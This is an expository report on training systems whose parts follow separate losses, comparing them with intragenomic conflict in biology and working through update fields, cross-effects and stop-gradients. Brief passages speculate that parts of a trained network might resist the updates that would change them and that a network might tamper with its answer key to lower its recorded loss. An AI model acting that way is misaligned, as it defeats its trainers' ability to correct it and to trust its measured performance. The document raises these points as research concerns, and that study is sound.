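# Systems trained with separate losses: what conflict in GANs, actor-critic methods and reward-model training shows about unity of purpose

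## What does it mean for a trained system to have one purpose?

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by a training procedure. In the simplest case, training adjusts every parameter to lower the same score, called the loss. Some systems instead have parts that learn from different scores. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator, which produces artificial images or other data, and a discriminator, which learns to tell this data from real data. Meanwhile, the generator learns to produce data that the discriminator misclassifies as real. An actor-critic system has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns to predict how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions guide the actor's learning. In training with a reward model, a common way of making chatbots more helpful,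 one network learns from human or other judgements to score outputs, and a second network learns to produce outputs that score highly.

All of these are separate-loss systems, which have components (sets of parameters) that training updates on different losses. In a single-loss system, training updates every parameter to lower the same loss. It is not obvious that a GAN is two agents at odds, or that an ordinary image classifier is one thing with one job. Describing the classifier this way assumes that a single loss must give the trained system a single purpose. This assumption has a close parallel in biology, where philosophers have worked out in some detail when a collection of evolved parts counts as one agent.

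### Losses, gradients and rewards

A loss measures how badly a system does on some data. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as its main example. AlexNet takes in a picture and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. During training, the loss is high if AlexNet gave the correct category a low probability and close to zero if it gave it a high one. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the correct category gets a slightly higher probability next time.

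The adjustment is called a gradient step. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size.

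Backpropagation is the standard method for computing the gradient. For example, a toy network with two parameters multiplies its input by $w$ and then multiplies the result by $v$. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. With $w = v = 1$, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The loss falls at a rate of 8 per unit increase in the output. Backpropagation starts from this rate and works back towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus. Since $v$ multiplies an intermediate value of 2, the loss falls at a rate of 16 per unit increase in $v$. The parameter $w$ is one stage earlier, and the chain rule gives it a rate of 16 as well. A step with learning rate $\eta = 0.01$ moves both parameters to 1.16, the output to about 2.69 and the loss to about 10.9. Both parameter changes were computed from the same loss, even though $w$ affects the output only through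 $v$. Large networks are trained in the same way, with billions of parameters.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to increase a reward, which is a loss with the sign reversed. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as its reward. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. (In a system with several components, "policy" also names the component that chooses the actions or writes the outputs.) Unlike when a system learns to label pictures, the reward does not indicate which action would have been right, and each action affects what the system observes next. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a position where points are available, so training has to estimate the later rewards an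 action makes possible as well as its immediate reward.

### Functions for parts, goals for wholes

Evolutionary biologists often write about organisms as if they were agents. They say, for example, that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold, or that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, treats such sentences as metaphors. A honeybee's nervous system is too simple for it to want such a thing, and the sentence describes what the behaviour is for in evolutionary terms. Biologists already call that the behaviour's function, which raises the question of what talk of goals adds.

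Okasha attributes functions to individual traits, but goals only to the whole organism. A meerkat's warning behaviour has a function, for example, but the goal of warning its companions belongs to the meerkat. Moving from talk of functions to talk of goals commits us to the claim that the organism's traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall goal, its fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring). Okasha calls this unity of purpose. He models it on human agency, where a person's goals must more or less cohere and their actions must tend to further those goals. Small lapses are normal, but if someone is sufficiently divided, we can't say what they are trying to achieve.

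An organism whose traits each have a function would still lack this unity if those functions worked against each other. Okasha argues that to rule this out, the genes behind the traits need "identical evolutionary interests". "Interests" is shorthand here, meaning that a change is in a gene's interest if it leads to more copies of that gene in later generations.

His main example of failure is a fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X chromosome and produce daughters, and half carry his Y chromosome and produce sons. Some males have an X chromosome with "sperm killer" genes, which disrupt sperm formation so that no Y-bearing sperm appear. These males make far fewer viable sperm than normal ones. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, even though it does the male no good.

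To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a normal male fathers 100 offspring. His X goes to the 50 daughters, his Y to the 50 sons, and a gene on any other chromosome (an autosome) to about 50 of the hundred. Now suppose the sperm killer cuts the total to 70, all of them daughters. The X is then in 70 offspring, up from 50, while an autosomal gene is in about 35, down from 50, and the Y is in none. The X gains as long as the total stays above 50, but autosomal genes lose as soon as it falls below 100. (This ignores the fact that sons become more valuable as a population fills up with daughters.) Most of the fly's traits, such as its mating behaviour, still promote its reproduction, but sperm killing reduces it, and a biologist who treated the fly as a fully unified agent would misunderstand why it happens.

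Sperm killers are the exception because meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs, is usually fair. Each of an organism's two versions of a gene has a 50% chance of ending up in any given sperm or egg. The number of copies a gene leaves is its share of the sperm or eggs multiplied by the number of offspring they produce. Because fair meiosis fixes that share, a gene can leave more copies only by helping its carrier have more offspring, which helps the carrier's other genes too. In *Genes did misalignment first*, Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, calls meiosis a form of genetic government. She considers recombination, the reshuffling of genes in each generation, even more important because it stops groups of genes from staying together long enough to benefit at the expense of the rest. Okasha adds other mechanisms with similar effects, including programmed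 cell death and the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent.

Unity can also fail when an organism's own genes agree perfectly. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, which climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging serves the ant, but its climbing serves the fluke, because the fluke's genome has a different route to the next generation and has gained some control over the ant's body.

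### Potential and actual conflict

The argument from fair meiosis assumed that one offspring is as good as another and that a gene spreads only through its carrier's own young. Neither is true in general. Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The Meaning of Intragenomic Conflict*, drop both assumptions. They count the copies a gene leaves through its carrier and through all the carrier's relatives, weighting each individual by relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the individual carries a copy of the gene. If some change in the organism alters the reproductive success of individual $j$ by $\Delta\alpha_{aj}$, and gene $a$ has relatedness $r_{aj}$ to that individual, then the effect on gene $a$ is

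$$\Delta H_a = \sum_j \Delta\alpha_{aj}\, r_{aj}$$

Selection on gene $a$ favours the change if this sum is positive. Intragenomic conflict arises when the sum is positive for one gene and negative for another in the same organism, so selection on the two genes pushes the trait in opposite directions.

If a father cares for his daughters, he reduces his own reproduction by $C$ and increases theirs by $B$. An autosomal gene of his has a one-half chance of being in any given daughter, so it gains if $C/B$ is below 1/2. A gene on his X chromosome is in every daughter, so it gains if $C/B$ is below 1. Both genes gain when $C/B$ is below 1/2, and both lose when it is above 1. They conflict only between 1/2 and 1, where the X-linked gene gains at the autosomal gene's expense. Gardner and Ubeda work through two more cases of the same form, one for each of the other ways they think genes can come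 to differ.

| Trait in a male | What the genes differ in | Autosomal gene gains if $C/B$ is below | X-linked gene gains if $C/B$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping siblings who share his mother but perhaps not his father | Which parent they came from | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Caring for his daughters | Which offspring they go to | 1/2 | 1 |
| Growing a costly ornament that wins mates | How often their carrier is male | 1/2 | 1/3 |

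Unequal stakes are therefore necessary for conflict but not sufficient. In every row, the two genes gain or lose different amounts at almost any price, but they conflict only when the price is between the two thresholds.

It also matters whether a conflict has any effect. Gardner and Ubeda borrow the terms "battleground" and "resolution" for this. To map the battleground, a biologist imagines giving each gene in turn full control of the trait and checks whether the results differ. To work out the resolution, the biologist models what happens when the genes share control. In general terms, two parts of a system are in potential conflict if full control by one would produce a different result from full control by the other. They are in actual conflict if one shifts the result at the other's expense. The X and Y chromosomes of an ordinary fly are in potential conflict over the make-up of its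 sperm, since an X with full control would leave the Y out. The conflict stays potential as long as meiosis is fair, but becomes actual if one chromosome carries a gene that kills sperm carrying the other.

Even fair meiosis leaves some potential for conflict between genes. Genes from the mother and genes from the father are equally likely to enter sperm and eggs, but they can benefit differently from help given to half-siblings, who share only one parent. Gardner and Ubeda point out that several earlier definitions excluded such cases because they covered only conflict between genes with different modes of transmission.

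Two of their other observations are useful for thinking about machines. First, mutations can have opposite effects without being in conflict. If the animals in a population are too small, selection may favour a mutation that makes them slightly too large, and then another that makes them a little smaller. Both mutations spread because they bring the animals closer to the best size, but a widely used older definition wrongly counted this as conflict. Second, real conflict doesn't always harm the organism. If maternal and paternal genes have different optima for how much to help relatives, the average of the two is exactly the organism's own optimum. Harm occurs when the outcome matches only one set of genes' optimum, or when both sets escalate.

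Okasha's phrase about identical interests is hard to take literally. Genes on the X chromosome alone can differ from the rest of the genome in every way shown in the table, so hardly any sexually reproducing animal would pass a test that ruled out potential conflict. Okasha requires only that intragenomic conflict be "largely absent", and he credits the unity of most organisms to mechanisms that suppress it. The workable condition is that little actual conflict remains, and systems can meet it to different degrees.

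### The single-loss premise

The corresponding claim about machines, the single-loss premise, is that if all parts of a system are trained on one loss, the trained parts share one purpose. The premise draws on an analogy between a shared loss and fair meiosis. Under fair meiosis, a gene can spread only by helping the organism reproduce. In a single-loss system, a parameter changes only because of its effect on the common loss. A component with its own loss would then be the counterpart of the sperm-killing X, because each can succeed without helping the whole.

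There is some simple mathematics in favour of this. After one small gradient step on a loss $L$, the change in the loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

with one term for each parameter. Every term is zero or negative, so to this approximation no parameter's own movement makes the common loss worse. If a second component followed a different loss, the terms that its parameters contributed to the change in $L$ could have either sign.

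The formula describes updates, but the premise is a much stronger claim about the parts of a finished system and what they are for. The gap between the two does not take quite the same form in biology. Genes have interests, in the shorthand sense, because they make copies of themselves and some leave more copies than others. Parameters don't copy themselves, and each one remains after every gradient step with a slightly different value. A parameter's "interest" could mean little other than the loss on which training updates it, and in that sense the parameters of a single-loss system have identical interests by definition. But that definition doesn't guarantee that the structures that form in the trained network have functions that fit together. In Okasha's argument, identical interests secure complementary functions, and somebody has to show that the same step holds for machines.

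The premise seems to be assumed more often than argued, and it is hard to find anyone who shows it. Elmore comes close to stating the analogy when she compares natural selection with gradient descent and meiosis with a system of government, but she does not endorse it. She thinks recombination is the most important device for keeping genes aligned, and that gradient descent has no direct counterpart to it. Replying to a reader, she wonders whether the loss (she calls it the cost function) might play a similar part, but concedes that she "can't quite make the analogy work". She mainly uses the comparison as a warning. Some genes cheat meiosis, and she speculates that parts of a trained network might likewise come to resist the updates that would change them.

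Butlin relies on something like the premise without stating it. He holds that training gives functions to parts in much the way that natural selection does. If a feature of a network persists because of an effect it had, its function is to produce that effect. A whole system has a goal only if it learns to choose outputs for the sake of later reward. On this view DQN has a goal, while AlexNet has only a function, because its outputs did not affect its next inputs. Like Okasha, Butlin assigns functions to parts and goals to wholes. But he attributes goals to whole systems because they interact with an environment over time, and he never asks whether the functions of their parts might be antagonistic. The question hardly seems to arise for DQN, which has one game score to maximise, and this is presumably why the premise goes unnoticed.

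Others have doubted that one training process produces one agent. *Selection processes for subagents* raises the possibility that the processes that may have produced several competing subagents in the human brain also operate when engineers train neural networks.

GANs, actor-critic systems and reward models test the other half of the analogy. If the single loss is what keeps the parts of an ordinary network from conflicting, then parts trained on different losses should conflict, and the conflict should get worse the more the losses differ. Finding such conflict would make the analogy more credible, but it would not prove the premise, because conflict might have more than one source. Maternal and paternal genes, for example, can conflict even when meiosis is perfectly fair.

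### Coherent behaviour and common training

Unity of purpose has recently entered the debate about what would make an AI system an agent. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) starts by distinguishing two ways of attributing goals. For an instrumentalist, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal makes sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known view of this kind. This approach requires some coherence, because attributing goals to a system does not make sense of behaviour that keeps undoing itself. Realists look for actual internal states that represent goals and influence the choice of actions. They can identify these states one at a time without requiring the goals to fit together, so a realist could find a dozen well-formed goals in a system whose actions constantly defeat one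 another.

Shea thinks realists should add coherence as a requirement for agency. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary posted in April 2026, he gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends. The guest can weigh these against each other in many ways, but the weighting has to be fairly stable. Someone who sacrifices standing for food one moment and food for standing the next will end up with little of either, however cleverly they calculate each move. Shea also argues that the danger grows with sophistication, since a system with more elaborate ways of pursuing goals has more ways to undermine its own efforts. He concludes that mechanisms for keeping behaviour coherent are one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent. In *Intro to the Symposium*, the editors' overview of the journal issue for which Shea wrote the paper,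 Sprevak and Fallon write that an agent's representations have to cohere and that something has to keep them coherent.

Shea cites biologists' habit of treating organisms as rational agents as an instance of the same requirement. But he requires that a system behave coherently and have mechanisms that produce this coherence, not that its parts share an origin in training. He writes that engineers could build in the necessary capacities through the design of the architecture or through training. Okasha's condition concerns why the traits evolved, and the single-loss premise likewise concerns how the parts came to be as they are. To conclude from that premise that a system is an agent in Shea's sense, one must also assume that parts with a common history will behave coherently together.

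A system can have a single loss without having a single purpose, and the reverse is also possible. AlexNet was trained on one loss, but that loss scored each picture separately, so nothing in its training favoured a stable trade-off between goals across a series of outputs. An engineer could train one component of a delivery robot to save time and another to save battery, using separate losses, and then add a fixed rule for how many minutes a unit of charge is worth. The robot would make that trade-off in the same way every day, although it wasn't trained on a single loss.

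## When do several losses amount to a single loss?

Two components can have different losses and still train exactly as they would on a single shared loss. Suppose an engineer trains a delivery robot's route planner to minimize time plus battery use, and trains its motor controller to minimize the same sum plus a road toll that depends only on the route. The controller can't affect the toll, so its updates are the same as they would be without it, and both components in effect follow the planner's loss. We therefore have to compare the updates that a system's losses produce, not just their formulas, to tell whether the losses really differ.

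### The update field

Let one component have a single parameter $x$ and the loss $L_1(x,y)$, and let the other have a single parameter $y$ and the loss $L_2(x,y)$. (The test has the same form for components with many parameters.) Each loss may depend on both parameters, although each component can change only its own. The update field is the list of both components' gradients, each on that component's own loss, at every setting of the parameters:

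$$v(x,y) = \left(\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial x},\ \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial y}\right)$$

A training step moves $(x,y)$ to $(x,y) - \eta\, v(x,y)$. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) call the list $v(x,y)$ the simultaneous gradient and warn that there is generally no reason to expect it to be the gradient of any single function.

Sometimes a single function $\phi(x,y)$ has exactly these two derivatives. Updating the components separately is then the same as gradient descent on $\phi$, which is their common loss. If $\phi$ is the height of a landscape, the two derivatives at each point form an arrow pointing uphill. Anyone who walks round a loop in a landscape climbs as much as they descend, so if a walker could follow the arrows uphill all the way round a loop and arrive back at the start, no such $\phi$ exists.

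The test for this uses the matrix of the field's derivatives:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 L_1}{\partial x^2} & \dfrac{\partial^2 L_1}{\partial x\,\partial y} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial x\,\partial y} & \dfrac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial y^2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-right entry is the rate at which the gradient for $x$ changes as $y$ moves, and the bottom-left entry is the rate at which the gradient for $y$ changes as $x$ moves. If a common loss $\phi$ exists, both entries equal $\partial^2\phi/\partial x\,\partial y$, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. The matrix must then be symmetric. Conversely, if the losses are smooth and defined at every setting of the parameters, and the matrix is symmetric everywhere, then a common loss exists.

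Game theorists call this situation a potential game. A game is a set of players who each control some choices and each have a payoff (or a loss) that may depend on everyone's choices. In a potential game, which Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, one function, the potential, tracks the change in any player's payoff when that player alone changes its choice. The potential need not equal any player's payoff, because $L_1$ can contain any term in $y$ alone, as the controller's loss contained the toll, without affecting how $x$ trains. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*, call a game made up only of such terms non-strategic, since they never change how a player compares its own options.

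Monderer and Shapley also allowed each player's payoff its own positive weight. This matters in practice because tripling $L_2$ will usually make the matrix stop being symmetric, even though it only makes $y$ learn three times as fast. It therefore seems sensible to count two losses as one if some positive rescaling makes the matrix symmetric. The weights must be positive because a negative weight would turn a component that lowers its loss into one that raises it.

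Balduzzi and colleagues go further and split the matrix in two:

$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(J - J^\top)$$

where $J^\top$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped. $S$ is symmetric, and $A$ is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and ordinary gradient descent will do. If $S$ is zero everywhere, they call it a Hamiltonian game, after the branch of mechanics that describes orbits, because training with very small steps conserves a quantity much like energy. Most games have some of both.

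$S$ is not the part of a game in which the players agree, nor is $A$ the part in which they conflict. Zhou and colleagues point out that although the matrix always splits at each point, the game itself cannot in general be written as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian game. The symmetric parts at different points need not fit together into the matrix of any one game. When the losses are quadratic, the matrix is the same everywhere and the game does split this way, but even then the two parts do not correspond to agreement and conflict.

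### Three pairs of losses

In the matching pair, both components have the loss $(x-y)^2$. The update field is $(2(x-y),\ -2(x-y))$ and the matrix is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is symmetric, as it had to be. From $(1,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, $x$ falls to 0.8, $y$ rises to 0.2, and the loss drops from 1 to 0.36. Every further step cuts the gap to 60% of what it was, and both parameters settle at 0.5.

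The opposed pair has $L_1 = xy$ and $L_2 = -xy$, so anything one component gains the other loses. The field is $(y, -x)$, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

No positive rescaling can make 1 equal to −1, so there is no common loss. The matrix is purely antisymmetric, and Balduzzi and colleagues use a general version of this game to show what follows. The field goes round and round the origin, which is the only point where both gradients vanish. With infinitely small steps the parameters would circle it for ever at a constant distance. Actual steps make things worse. Each simultaneous update replaces $x$ with $x - \eta y$ and $y$ with $y + \eta x$, so that

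$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. A pair that starts at $(1,0)$ is about 1.64 from the origin after 100 steps and keeps spiralling outwards.

This changes if $y$ is updated after $x$, using the new value of $x$. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ then stays constant from step to step. Starting from $(1,0)$, the distance from the origin stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, so training no longer diverges, but it doesn't converge either.

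One might hope to avoid the trouble by training both components on the sum of their losses. Here the sum is zero at every setting, its gradient is zero too, and neither parameter would ever move. The opposition was the entire training signal. Training both on $xy$ would restore a signal but reverse what the second component learns. (The original minimax form of GAN training also gives its two networks losses that sum to zero.)

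Balduzzi and colleagues propose a different fix, symplectic gradient adjustment, which adds a correction computed from $A$ to every update. In the opposed pair, the correction points toward the origin. At full strength, with a step size of 0.1, it turns the 1% growth in squared distance into an 18% reduction. The losses remain exactly opposed, so a pair of components can converge without their objectives becoming more aligned.

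The tracking pair has $L_1 = (x-2)^2/2$ and $L_2 = (y-x)^2/2$. The first component has to bring $x$ to 2, and the second has to bring $y$ to wherever $x$ is, much as a critic has to keep up with a changing actor. The field is $(x-2,\ y-x)$, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving $x$ changes the gradient for $y$, but moving $y$ doesn't change the gradient for $x$. The matrix therefore isn't symmetric, and rescaling can't make it symmetric because no positive multiple of −1 is zero. So the tracking pair, like the opposed pair, has no common loss.

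The tracking pair still trains well. From $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, $x$ moves toward 2 and $y$ follows it. $L_2$ starts at zero, rises to about 0.30 around the tenth step as $y$ falls behind, and then declines. After 100 steps both losses are below one millionth. Both are exactly zero at $x = y = 2$, so they can reach their minimum together. The lack of a common loss therefore does not imply conflict, and diagnosing conflict from the matrix alone would give the wrong answer here. Doubling $L_2$ even makes the antisymmetric part of the tracking pair's matrix identical to that of the opposed pair.

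### Cross-effects

What the symmetry test leaves out is whether one component's learning makes the other's loss better or worse. The cross-effect measures this. When the first component updates, $x$ moves by $-\eta\,\partial L_1/\partial x$, and $L_2$ changes at a rate of $\partial L_2/\partial x$ per unit of that movement. To first order, the cross-effect of $x$'s update on $L_2$ is

$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta\, \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial x}$$

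and the cross-effect of $y$'s update on $L_1$ has the same form with the roles exchanged. For a component with many parameters, the product becomes a sum over them. A negative cross-effect means that the update helps the other component, and a positive one means that it does harm. Half of the formula, $\partial L_2/\partial x$, does not appear in the update field at all, since no component ever follows it. The field records only what each component does, so it can't tell us what this costs the other.

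Pairing the symmetry test with the cross-effect is this report's own method, not a standard one. It is useful only if the two tests can disagree in both directions. The tracking pair has no common loss and no lasting conflict. Balduzzi and colleagues give the opposite case, with $L_1 = x^2 + y^2$ and $L_2 = -(x^2+y^2)$. These losses are exact opposites, yet the pair has the common loss $x^2 - y^2$. Each component raises the other's loss only through the non-strategic terms, which the symmetry test ignores.

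A more familiar example of rivalry with a common loss is a market with two firms. They produce $x$ and $y$ units at no cost, and the price is $12 - x - y$. Their profits are $x(12-x-y)$ and $y(12-x-y)$, and each firm's loss is minus its profit. Both off-diagonal entries of the matrix are 1, so it is symmetric, and the common loss is $x^2 + y^2 + xy - 12x - 12y$. Nobody would say that the firms have one purpose. If each produces 3 units, each earns 18. But either firm can then earn more by producing a little extra, which lowers the other's profit. If both adjust their output by gradient steps, they descend the common loss to 4 units each, where both earn less, 16 each.

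| Pair | Common loss? | Cross-effect on $L_2$ of updating $x$ | Cross-effect on $L_1$ of updating $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Yes | $-4\eta(x-y)^2$ | $-4\eta(x-y)^2$ |
| Opposed | No | $\eta y^2$ | $\eta x^2$ |
| Tracking | No | $\eta(x-y)(2-x)$ | 0 |
| Two firms | Yes | $\eta y(12-2x-y)$ | $\eta x(12-x-2y)$ |

Cross-effects are never positive in the matching pair and never negative in the opposed pair. In the tracking pair, $x$ raises $L_2$ while it moves towards 2 ahead of $y$ and lowers $L_2$ when it moves towards $y$, but $y$ never affects $L_1$. The firms harm each other as long as each still has an incentive to expand.

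Cross-effects also have limits. They are first-order estimates for one setting of the parameters, and the tracking pair shows that temporary harm can be part of a process that ends well for both components. They are also zero wherever training comes to rest. At the origin, the opposed pair has no cross-effects, but the first component could push $xy$ down without limit if it controlled both parameters. In the terms suggested by Gardner and Ubeda's work on genes, cross-effects detect actual conflict, but finding potential conflict requires asking what each component would do with full control.

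### Stop-gradients

The tracking pair can be rewritten so that it seems to have a single loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(y - \mathrm{sg}(x)\big)^2$$

The symbol sg stands for a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as fixed during an update even though the parameters influence it. The update uses the current value of $x$ to compute the error in $y$ but doesn't adjust $x$ to reduce that error. Every parameter appears to follow $L$, but the updates are those of the tracking pair, which follow no single function. Determining whether a network is a single-loss system therefore requires checking its code for stop-gradients as well as its loss.

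Removing the stop-gradient gives the pair a true common loss but changes what $x$ learns. Suppose $y$ can't go above 1. With the stop-gradient, $x$ still reaches its target of 2. Without it, $x$ stops at 1.5, halfway between that target and $y$, which is stuck at 1. Engineers often use a stop-gradient to prevent this kind of compromise.

Some systems fail completely without a stop-gradient, which blocks gradients from flowing through part of the computation. Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, for example by showing it two different crops of the same picture. An encoder turns each crop into a list of numbers, and a predictor tries to guess one list from the other. The encoder could make this trivial by producing the same list for every picture, a failure known as collapse. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, which computes the list to be guessed with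 a slowly changing average of past encoders and lets no gradient flow through that copy. The paper conjectured that BYOL's updates do not descend any joint loss, and compared it to a GAN in this respect.

In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove the conjecture for losses based on squared distance. They use the symmetry test to show that for typical data the off-diagonal parts of the matrix do not match, whether the method uses a moving average or a plain stop-gradient. They also prove that when the encoder and predictor are linear, minimising the original loss without either device always ends in collapse.

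A version with one number per component shows both results. The encoder multiplies its input by $\theta$ and the predictor multiplies the result by $\psi$. The two crops are numbers $a$ and $b$, with $a^2$ and $b^2$ averaging 1 and $ab$ averaging 0.8, and the loss is the average of $(\psi\theta a - \theta b)^2/2$. The full gradient for $\theta$ is $\theta(\psi^2 - 1.6\psi + 1)$. The bracket is never below 0.36, so every small step shrinks $\theta$ towards zero, which is collapse. With a stop-gradient on the target $\theta b$, the gradient for $\theta$ becomes $\theta(\psi^2 - 0.8\psi)$. This is zero at $\psi = 0.8$, the predictor's best setting, so $\theta$ can settle at a useful value instead of collapsing. But the off-diagonal entries are now $\theta(2\psi - 0.8)$ and $\theta(2\psi - 1.6)$, which differ whenever $\theta$ isn't zero, so the encoder and predictor no longer have a common loss.

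There is little conflict between the encoder and predictor, because both work on the same prediction error and the predictor succeeds only if the encoder gives it useful input. Still, training without a common loss has drawbacks. When Ponce and colleagues trained a video model for 300,000 steps, neither method appeared to converge, although the model's accuracy at recognising actions improved for part of the run. Balduzzi and colleagues list the lack of any single measure of progress among the basic difficulties of training with several losses.

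Whether a system has a common loss can also depend on how fast its parts learn. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) summarises earlier results on BYOL in small artificial worlds with finitely many states. If the predictor reaches its optimum before every encoder step, then under further assumptions, such as symmetric transitions between states, the encoder steadily lowers a substitute objective. Similarly, if $y$ in the tracking pair caught up completely after every step, only $x$ would have anything left to learn, and training would be descent on $L_1$.

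### Nash equilibrium and the ignored channel

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices at which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The tracking pair has one at $x=y=2$, the opposed pair has one at the origin, and the two firms have one at 4 units each. The firms' case shows that the condition is weak, because both firms would prefer 3 units each but neither can bring that about alone.

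Abram Demski, in *Partial Agency*, connects this idea to stop-gradients. He observes that a player's strategy affects its payoff through two channels. One is the direct effect of its actions. The other is the reaction of players who know its strategy and choose their own accordingly. If $f(s, s')$ is the payoff, with the direct effect in the first place and the reaction in the second, then an equilibrium strategy $s^*$ satisfies

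$$s^* = \arg\max_s f(s, s^*)$$

The player picks the best $s$ for the first place while holding the second fixed, even though both will actually change together. Demski describes this as sending the gradient through one channel and stopping it in the other. He finds this a strange way to optimise because it misses possible gains. For example, in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver with a reputation for going straight does better than the equilibrium strategy allows.

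The firms make the size of the missed gain easy to calculate. Zucchet and Sacramento (2022), in *Beyond backpropagation*, review methods for training one component while taking account of how another will respond. The problem goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg's work in the 1930s on games with a leader and a follower. If $y$ always moves to its best response, the leader's full gradient is

$$\frac{dL_1}{dx} = \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial y}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}$$

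Ordinary separate updates keep only the first term, which is zero when each firm produces 4 units, so training stops there. The other term is $-4 \times \tfrac12 \times 1 = -2$, so the leader's loss would still fall if the leader produced more. A firm that took its rival's response into account would produce 6 units, the rival would cut back to 3, and their profits would be 18 and 9. Using the full formula on large networks takes a lot of computation because it requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, so engineers who want the extra term usually have to approximate it.

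Ignoring a channel is sometimes right. Demski's main example is belief. When a prediction and the world disagree, we want the prediction to change, not the world. Imagine that a central bank publishes the probability $p$ of a bank run, and that publishing it makes the true probability $0.2 + 0.6p$, because worried customers withdraw their money. If training treats the true probability as fixed and moves $p$ towards it, $p$ settles at 0.5, where the forecast is correct. If training instead follows the full effect of $p$ on its expected squared error, $p$ moves away from 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1. The forecast is then false, but its expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.20 because an extreme forecast makes the outcome easier to predict.

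*stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies this effect in general and shows that several training methods that ignore a forecast's influence lead to self-consistent forecasts. It treats these forecasts as equilibria of a game and warns that they can still be harmful. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the benign one.

Demski thinks that ordinary supervised learning ignores channels by default. Suppose part of a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. Training would penalise that part for the worse answer and credit whichever parts answered the later question. He concludes that a network's parts don't coordinate to get the lowest overall loss. He asks whether such a system is a collection of agents holding each other back, but doesn't find this the most useful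 description. One reader objected that training may still produce a network that pursues a low recorded loss by any means, including tampering with the answer key. A stop-gradient restricts which gradients the updates follow, but doesn't guarantee what the trained network will do.

Each of the two channels can be a separate component. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) concerns networks that learn to build objects, such as molecules, with probabilities proportional to a reward. A sampler chooses sequences of building steps, and the main network corrects its errors on them. If both updates lower the expected error and one network plays both parts, the updates add up exactly to the full gradient of the expected error. In some training methods, however, the sampler is trained to find sequences with large errors. Merging that sampler and the main network in the same way gives an update rule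 that no longer preserves the desired solution. The opposed pair gives a simpler example. If $x$ and $y$ are the same number $\theta$ and both updates lower $xy$, they add up to $2\theta$, the gradient of $\theta^2$, but if one update is reversed, they cancel.

### A network as a game among its weights

A network with one loss can also be described as a game with many players. *Deep Learning Games* (Schuurmans and Zinkevich, 2016) assigns a player to every unit that isn't an input. Each player chooses the weights, or parameters, on its unit's incoming connections, and all players receive the same payoff, minus the training loss. One could equally give every weight its own player. A game with identical payoffs is the simplest potential game. Its matrix is the table of second derivatives of one function, so it is always symmetric. To first order, no player's update can harm another.

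The formal result requires additional players, who choose straight-line approximations to the loss and to each unit's response. Schuurmans and Zinkevich prove that, if the units are smooth and convex, the Nash equilibria of this larger game correspond exactly to the critical points of training, where the gradient is zero. If the weights have limits, points where a limit blocks further descent also count. These points are global minima in a single-layer network with a convex loss, but they need not be in deeper networks.

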